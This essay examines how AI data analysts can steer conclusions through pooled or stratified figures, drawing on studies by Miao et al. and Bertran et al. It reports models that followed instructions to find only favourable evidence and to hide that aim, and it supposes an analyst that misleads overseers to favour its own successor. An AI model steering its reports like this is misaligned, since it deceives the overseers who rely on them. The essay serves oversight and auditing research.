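As another check, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among the countries and survey years, which broke any link with attitudes to welfare. The personas still disagreed by 0.8 points, or 40% of the original gap. This disagreement must have come from how the agents searched and chose. The rest of the gap may have come from real patterns in the data that some methods pick up and others miss.

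In the first round, the two personas' results were nearly identical on all four questions. They moved apart over the next nine rounds as the agents tried different kinds of model. The gap widened further when each agent picked its main finding, because the agents tended to pick results that suited their personas better than their average results did. Someone who read only the final report would not see either process.

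### Pooled countries and separate countries

The agents also had to decide how to treat countries. A pooled analysis compares support for welfare across all countries and years with different levels of immigration, so the result may partly reflect other differences between countries such as Sweden and the United States. An analysis with country fixed effects removes the differences that are stable over time and measures how support changes within a country as immigration changes. This is closer to what most people mean by the effect of immigration, but it cannot remove the effects of other things that changed over the same years, such as unemployment.

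Miao and colleagues collected over 6,000 models from both personas and a neutral one to map the effect of these choices. After quality checks and review, 4,392 remained. About 71% of them gave a negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, and 29% gave a positive one. The table gives the odds ratio for a positive result with each choice, adjusted for the agents' other choices. The last column roughly converts these ratios into percentages, starting from the overall 29%.

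| Choice | Odds ratio for a positive result | Approximate share positive |
|---|---|---|
| Measure immigration by recent flows | 5.3 | 68% |
| Pool all countries | 1.4 | 36% |
| Compare within countries | 0.75 | 23% |
| Measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad | 0.11 | 4% |

The aggregation level shifted the results, but the measure of immigration shifted them far more. Agents with the pro-immigration persona were more likely to use immigration flows and less likely to use the share of the population born abroad. Across all the choices, agents tended to favour those that produced results their persona would agree with. A separate program could accurately predict the direction of a result from just a description of the analysis. The details that helped it most included the welfare question, the immigration measure and the countries in the sample. An overseer who required a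 particular way of handling countries would therefore have left the agents most of their freedom to choose.

The agents' notes show that a belief can affect how an agent interprets a pooled figure. Two agents with opposite personas got almost the same slightly negative results from pooled models. The anti-immigration agent described them as "consistently negative" and treated them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the pooled approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to add country fixed effects.

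The pro-immigration agent's objection is a good one, and would have been just as good if the pooled results had been positive. Most statisticians would want to see the within-country comparison. Within-country comparisons were also less likely than other comparisons to give the positive result the agent expected. But an analyst's beliefs can determine when they stop looking. They may accept a pooled figure they like, but keep checking one they dislike until the results improve.

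### What the reviews found

Miao and colleagues had AI review each chosen analysis so that the gap between personas would not simply reflect bad work. An AI agent first checked the analysis and corrected its statistics where necessary. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the analysis still had an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and the gaps between personas are calculated only from those. Neither persona had a clearly higher pass rate on any question.

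People with doctoral-level training in statistics then reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. They did not know that an AI had done the work or which persona it had. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 analyses (78%), while the average pass rate across individual reviewers was 69%.

An analysis passed review if a competent researcher could defend it as one reasonable approach, even if the reviewer would have done something else. Reviewers saw a summary of the data, measures, controls and method, but not the other 99 models the agent had fitted. They could therefore judge whether pooling the countries was acceptable, but not whether the agent had pooled them because it preferred the result it gave.

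The reviewers often disagreed, and GPT-5.4 matched the human majority on only 28 of the 40 analyses. Some of the analyses behind the reported gaps would probably have failed a stricter human review. But most of them looked acceptable to most experts, so careless errors are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement between the personas.

### Instructions to find support

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, compared the effect of holding a belief with the effect of being told to find evidence for it. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. The AI analysts tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets: whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI tools make programmers slower, and whether Americans who watch more television news have policy views that fit their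 political ideology more closely. Each analyst had to estimate a specified quantity and say whether the data supported the hypothesis.

Their five personas differed mainly in how strongly they pushed for a particular result:

- **Standard:** a neutral request for a rigorous analysis.
- **Negative:** the analyst suspects that the hypothesis is false.
- **Positive:** the analyst is already convinced that it is true.
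- **Confirmation-seeking:** the analyst must search for the strongest defensible evidence in favour.
- **Strong confirmation-seeking:** the analyst must maximise the evidence in favour by any means, and must leave the purpose of the exercise out of its report.

The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one, by 34 percentage points in the television study and 66 in the programming study. The share differed only modestly between the negative and positive personas, so giving an analyst a prior belief had much less effect than telling it to find support for the hypothesis.

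This seems to conflict with the large gaps that Miao and colleagues got from beliefs alone, but the two results may be compatible. Their personas' results barely differed in the first round, after ten models. The gap grew as the agents kept searching, and the agents were told to recall their perspective at the start of every round. Bertran and colleagues' analysts had no such reminders and did not have to fit 100 models. A belief may have little effect on a single quick analysis but a much larger one when an agent makes dozens of choices with it in mind. The studies also used different questions and models, so this explanation is only a guess.

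Analysts in the television study differed in whether they combined the years of the American election surveys, which ran from 1948 to 2020, or handled them separately. Combining the years could create a link that is absent within each year, as in the example of children's heights and mathematical knowledge. The analysts also differed in which characteristics they adjusted for, which type of regression they used and how they calculated uncertainty. Their estimates ranged from negative to positive, although they all had the same data and estimand.

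An AI auditor read the complete record of each run, including the code and intermediate results, and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 analyses. It rejected between 21% and 23% of the analyses from the negative, standard and positive personas, but 53% and 57% from the two confirmation-seeking ones. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them. Access to the full record evidently helped the auditor catch some of the most aggressive searches. In a few cases, however, an analyst had confused the direction of its own result, and the auditor did not always notice.

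The models also responded differently to the pressure. The auditor rejected 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's analyses under neutral instructions and 48% under the strongest ones. For Qwen3 Coder, the figures were 29% and 84%. A user who wanted a particular answer would have more analyses rejected, but would not need many to pass. Miao and colleagues say that one of their runs, with its 100 models, cost about $1.68 and took about 15 minutes.

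### Is there evidence of deliberate steering?

These experiments are good evidence that AI analysts can make mistakes about aggregation and that instructions can influence their conclusions. They do not show an AI analyst deciding for itself to mislead an overseer. Miao and colleagues supplied the agents' beliefs in their study. An agent that reports the result it finds most credible may, like a human researcher, be biased without trying to deceive anyone.

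The strong confirmation-seeking persona comes closest, because its reports hid the reason for the analysis. But a person had ordered both the search and the concealment. The result shows that someone could use an AI analyst to steer an overseer and that the models often complied, but not that they would do the same without the instruction.

The incident example could be turned into a more direct test. Researchers could give an AI analyst the same counts many times, sometimes saying that staff had assigned the tasks and sometimes that the new version had avoided the hard ones. They could also vary whether the new version was the analyst's own successor, a competitor's system or an unnamed product. A competent and impartial analyst would change its headline when the explanation for the mix of tasks changed, but not according to whose system it was.

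Even if the analyst favoured its own successor, the cause could be an unintended bias. To test this, the researchers could vary whether the overseer would also see the table of separate rates. If the analyst's notes showed that it had calculated those rates, and it reported the misleading total only when it expected nobody to see them, that would be much stronger evidence of deliberate steering than the misleading total alone.

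## Whether reviewers notice, and which reporting rules narrow the choice

A reviewer given a correct but misleading figure has to realise that another figure exists and then work out which one to trust. Experiments suggest that people often don't realise there is another figure unless something draws their attention to the groups. When something does, they tend to accept whatever account of the groups comes with the data.

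### How readers handle a reversal

*Simpson's Paradox and Causality*, by Bandyopadhyay, Greenwood and colleagues, describes a survey of 106 students. The researchers told them that girls graduate at a higher rate than boys in both of a district's two high schools, and asked whether it follows that girls have the higher rate in the district. Only 12% correctly answered that there was not enough information, while 83% said yes. When the same question came as inequalities between fractions, 29% got it right and 57% made the mistake. The students had no figures to examine, so the survey doesn't show whether they would have spotted a reversal in a table. But people who think a reversal is impossible have little reason to ask for the other set of figures.

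People also make the opposite mistake. In *Inductive Reasoning and Judgment Interference*, Fiedler, Freytag and Nickel (2003) presented data in which women were less successful than men overall but more successful at each of two universities. In the first five experiments, participants wrongly judged that women also did worse at each university, even when they were highly motivated. In the last three, participants could solve the problem when the researchers made the universities more prominent and added information about timing to clarify their causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this research as showing that people neglect the third variable even when they get salient cues, which fits the first five experiments better than the last three. It also cites a 1992 study by Schaller as evidence that statistical training and motivation can help.

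Waldmann and Hagmayer (1995), in *Causal Paradox*, tested how much depends on the story that comes with the data. They gave 36 students a two-page list of 80 fruit samples, showing whether each sample had been through irradiation and whether its quality was good. The list contained a reversal:

| Good-quality samples | Page 1 | Page 2 | Both pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irradiated | 16 of 36 (44%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
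| Not irradiated | 3 of 4 (75%) | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

The students rated the effect of irradiation from −10 (very harmful) to +10 (very helpful). Some read that the pages covered two types of fruit, which irradiation would probably affect differently. Their average rating was −4.3. Others read that the two pages belonged to two investigators, who had received their samples at random, and their average was +5.2. A third group heard nothing about the pages and averaged +4.8. (Half the students saw a mirror image of these data, and the averages allow for that.)

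Waldmann and Hagmayer conclude that the students behaved as they should, ignoring an irrelevant grouping and using a relevant one. But the story about the investigators doesn't fit the data well. If the samples had gone to the investigators at random after irradiation, a split as uneven as 36 against 4 would occur less than one time in a trillion. If each investigator instead decided which samples to irradiate and then graded them, the investigator could be a confounder, and the separate figures might be the right ones. The students had the information to question the story, but their ratings suggest that most accepted it. A presenter may therefore be able to get readers to ignore a grouping by describing it as irrelevant.

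Layout matters too. In a second experiment, 48 students judged whether a watering technique helped two types of desert plant to grow. When each type had its own page, the average rating was −2.3 if the instructions hinted that the technique might affect the two types differently, and −2.6 if they didn't. When the types were mixed together, the average was −3.8 with the hint and +0.8 without it. Every student could see each plant's type, but those who had neither a hint nor a sorted list tended to judge by the total.

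Some researchers have tried to help readers by animating the steps that lead to a plot or table. Pu, Kross and colleagues proposed such animations in *Datamations* (2021) and tested them in two large randomised experiments. *Datamator* (2023) describes a smaller test in which 40 people had to explain why people with PhDs earned less on average than people with less education, even though those with PhDs earned more in both industry and academia. The 20 who saw the animated steps did significantly better than the 20 who saw only the final charts.

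These participants knew there was something to explain. *VISPUR* (2023), which compared a visual tool with an ordinary table and bar charts, also asked its 21 participants whether an association was spurious. An overseer who receives one headline figure gets no such warning, so these studies can't show how often one would become suspicious.

### Why checking the arithmetic is not enough

In the invented incident report, the new version of a system had 41 incidents per 1,000 tasks and the old one had 90, although the new version had higher rates on both routine and hard tasks. An overseer who recalculates the 41 will find it correct, and checking the method may not reveal the reversal either, because dividing incidents by tasks is ordinary practice. Expert reviewers likewise passed most of the analyses in which AI analysts with opposite beliefs reached different conclusions.

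Suppose the new version had done 300 routine tasks with three incidents and 700 hard ones with 38. Its total would still be 41 in 1,000, but its incident rates would be 1.0% on routine tasks and 5.4% on hard ones, compared with the old version's 2.0% and 12.0%. Readers who saw only the totals could not tell this success from the original example.

To tell them apart, the overseer needs the number of tasks and incidents in each stratum for both versions. These counts give each version's mix of tasks and show how reliable the rates are. With two fewer incidents on hard tasks, the new version would have matched the old one in that row. A bar chart of the four rates would hide these counts, because a bar for 100 tasks looks the same as a bar for 900. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (2020), a catalogue of ways charts can mislead, lists such differences in group size as a source of Simpson's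 paradox.

The overseer also needs to know why the mixes differ, and which other splits, measures and periods the analyst tried. The analyst may have divided the tasks in several ways before finding one that made the new version look good. Human researchers rarely record all their discarded analyses, but an AI analyst's software can log them automatically. Miao and colleagues argue that AI makes this kind of search easier both to carry out and to audit. A single log is not enough, because someone could run the analyst 20 times and submit only the log from the run they liked. The overseer would need a record of every run on the dataset, kept by someone other than the presenter.

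### Rules for the presenter

Each view about which figure to report suggests a rule that an overseer could impose:

| Rule | What the presenter can no longer do | What the presenter can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Always give separate figures | Report only the total | The strata, and the standard mix for any summary |
| Always give the total | Pick convenient strata | Which cases to count |
| Follow a declared causal diagram | Split or pool without giving a reason | The variables and arrows in the diagram |
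| State the purpose and estimand | Leave the question vague | The purpose, and many details of the analysis |
| Show both levels with the mixes | Leave out the inconvenient level | The strata and the headline |

If staff kept hard tasks away from the new version, a rule that presenters must always give separate figures prevents the misleading headline only if the presenter splits the tasks by difficulty. Suppose each version did half its tasks in the morning and half in the afternoon. The old version had 50 incidents in the morning and 40 in the afternoon, and the new one had 21 and 20. The presenter could obey the rule by giving separate figures for morning and afternoon, and the new version would still look far ahead in both.

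Requiring more splits doesn't solve this. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) shows that a conclusion can reverse every time the analyst adds another factor, however many factors there are, so a presenter could stop at whichever factor gave the preferred answer.

Even when the overseer names the strata, the presenter can choose how to summarise them. With the old version's mix of tasks, the new version would have 19% more incidents than the old one (107 per 1,000 against 90). With the new version's mix, it would have 37% more (41 per 1,000 against 30). Both summaries are misleading if the new version itself hands hard tasks to people.

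A rule that reports must always give the total stops presenters from searching for convenient strata, but it rewards anyone who can influence the mix of tasks. If staff gave the new version only routine tasks, its rate would fall from 41 per 1,000 to 30 even though the system had not improved.

The presenter can also choose what to divide by. In the earlier case, the new version received 1,000 tasks, handed 600 to people, and had 23 incidents on the 400 it kept. That is 5.8% of the tasks it kept but 2.3% of those it received, and neither figure includes incidents that people had on the other 600.

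A rule to **follow a declared causal diagram** requires the presenter to say whether difficulty influenced which version got a task or the version influenced which tasks it kept. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay object that causal diagrams assume the kind of knowledge that statistical inference is supposed to provide. Experts can supply the arrows, but they must have inferred them from earlier data, and someone could question that inference too. This problem is serious when the causes are obscure, but less so here because the company's records should show who assigned each task.

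The records might show that both stories are partly true. Suppose staff gave the new version 900 routine tasks and only 300 hard ones, and it passed 200 of the hard ones to people. People had 10 incidents on those 200 tasks (5%), and the new version had 14 on the 100 it kept. That makes 24 incidents in 300 hard tasks, or 8%, compared with 12% for the old version.

If the company used this arrangement for the old version's mix of tasks, it would have about 65 incidents per 1,000, fewer than the old version's 90. The original total exaggerates the improvement, while the original separate rates make it look as if things got worse. This could easily happen in practice, though Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay wonder whether cases where neither table gives the right answer are just a mathematical artifice. The company can avoid the problem by recording each task's difficulty on arrival and counting its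 outcome no matter who finishes it.

One rule is that a report should state its purpose and its estimand, the quantity it aims to estimate. A suitable estimand would be the number of incidents per 1,000 tasks if a version received all the tasks that now arrive, counting any incidents on tasks it hands to people. Stating this settles most of the argument about whether to use pooled or separate figures, but the presenter can still choose which months to include, what counts as an incident and how to adjust for other differences.

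Those remaining choices can matter a lot. In one test, Miao and colleagues told every AI analyst to estimate the effect of immigrants' share of the population on a combined score for welfare support. This fixed the measure of immigration and the welfare question, but the analysts could still choose the countries, years, control variables and statistical method. The gap between the pro- and anti-immigration personas remained. Bertran and colleagues also fixed the estimand in advance, and instructions still had a large effect on the conclusions.

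A presenter who has seen the results can also choose an estimand to fit them. Researchers try to prevent this by preregistering their analyses, which means publishing an analysis plan before they know the results. For a recurring report, the overseer could write the plan once and apply it to every new version of the system.

A rule that reports must **show both levels with the mixes** lets a careful reader find the reversal without knowing in advance which level is right. The experiments suggest that many readers would still miss it, especially if the headline mentions only one level and the table comes much later. The overseer could require the headline to mention any disagreement, for example, "Incidents fell overall but rose on both routine and hard tasks, because the new version did mostly routine work." That headline is accurate whoever chose the tasks, and it prompts the reader to ask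 who chose them.

The presenter can still avoid the disagreement by splitting the tasks by time of day, so the rule works best if the overseer also specifies the split. To do that, the overseer needs to know enough about the work to realise that difficulty matters.

### The m-value

Even a presenter who follows these rules can try many analyses and report the most favourable one. Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the results that other reasonable analyses of the same data would give. They call it the m-value, short for "multiverse value":

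*m* = 2 × the smaller of P(*T* ≤ *t*₀) and P(*T* ≥ *t*₀).

Here *t*₀ is the reported result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a comparison set. The value *m* is twice the smaller of two shares: the share of analyses in the set with results at least as low as the reported one, and the share with results at least as high. Doubling allows for results that are extreme in either direction. If 2% of analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, *m* is 0.04.

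A p-value measures how often the same analysis would produce a result at least as extreme in new samples if there were no real effect. So a result can have a tiny p-value and still depend on an unusual choice of analysis.

AI analysts produce the comparison set. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues used the 4,392 models that had passed review, from agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas. The 60 runs cost roughly $100, and the same set can be used to check any number of reports on that question.

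Miao and colleagues used it to check 897 results from the 42 human teams who had studied the same surveys. One result was more than 12 standard errors below zero, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence, but its m-value was 0.03. Overall, 13.5% of the human results had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the set.

Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also reflect differences in how people and AI agents analyse data, since about a fifth of the human results came from types of model that the agents did not use.

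The m-value also depends on the agents that produce the comparison set. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with a different model and agent software, the ranking of the human results was very similar (a correlation of 0.93). The two sets also agreed 93% of the time on whether a result fell below 0.05. But 86.5% of the results were above that threshold in the first set, so calling every result normal would have agreed with it that often.

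The choice of personas could matter more. Suppose a result as favourable as the reported one appears in 4% of analyses by sympathetic agents, 1% of those by neutral agents and none of those by hostile agents. If the set contains equal numbers of each, *m* is about 0.03. If the presenter uses only sympathetic agents, *m* rises to 0.08 and the result no longer looks unusual at the 0.05 threshold. The overseer should therefore choose the agents and their instructions, or at least see them.

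The m-value has a more basic limitation for choices between pooled and separate figures. Suppose half of the AI analysts report the total from the incident data, half report a rate adjusted for difficulty, and the two groups reach opposite conclusions. Whichever conclusion the presenter reports, *m* is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the result doesn't look unusual. If 98 of 100 analysts use the total and two adjust for difficulty, the adjusted result has an m-value of 0.04 and looks suspicious, even if it's correct.

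An m-value therefore shows whether a result is unusual, not whether it is wrong. The full set of results would be more useful here, because the overseer could see that the analyses fall into two groups, depending on whether they adjust for difficulty. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing such a range of results, and the full prompts, with any AI-generated analysis. If the presenter disclosed the prompts honestly, they would reveal any instruction to search for favourable evidence.

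### Too many breakdowns

One objection to these rules is that they give busy people more to read. An overseer who receives 20 tables may not study any of them, and the one that matters may be hard to find. More comparisons also produce more false alarms. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* notes that an analyst who makes enough choices is likely to find something that looks significant by chance.

Suppose a weekly report compares two equally good versions, dividing tasks in ten ways with two rows for each. If each of the 20 rows has an independent 5% chance of showing a significant difference, then each week there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Staff who investigate every alarm will waste a lot of time and may start to ignore them.

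The overseer doesn't need every breakdown in the main report, though. The report could contain the total, one split the overseer chose in advance, and a link to a list of everything else the analyst tried. Any search through the other splits could use a stricter significance threshold. Testing each of 20 rows at 0.25% instead of 5% would keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The stricter threshold would also miss more real problems, so it makes sense for the exploratory splits but not for the one chosen in advance.

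A program could also remove splits that are too weak to matter, using the earlier test that multiplies the difference between the mixes by the difference between the strata. For difficulty, the mixes differ by 60 percentage points and the incident rates by 10 or 11, so the unequal mixes shift the total by at least six points, enough to reverse the new version's 4.9-point lead. If another variable's mixes differed by five points and its rates by four, the effect would be only 0.2 points, and the overseer could safely leave that table out.

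Researchers are already building tools to find important splits, such as the one presented in *De-paradox Tree* (2026). Its example is a job-training programme whose participants earned less than non-participants overall but more within both groups, Black and non-Black. The paper warns that without such tools, officials might end a useful programme because of the misleading total. A tool like this could alert the overseer to task difficulty, but the overseer would still have to find out whether staff or the new version had chosen the tasks.
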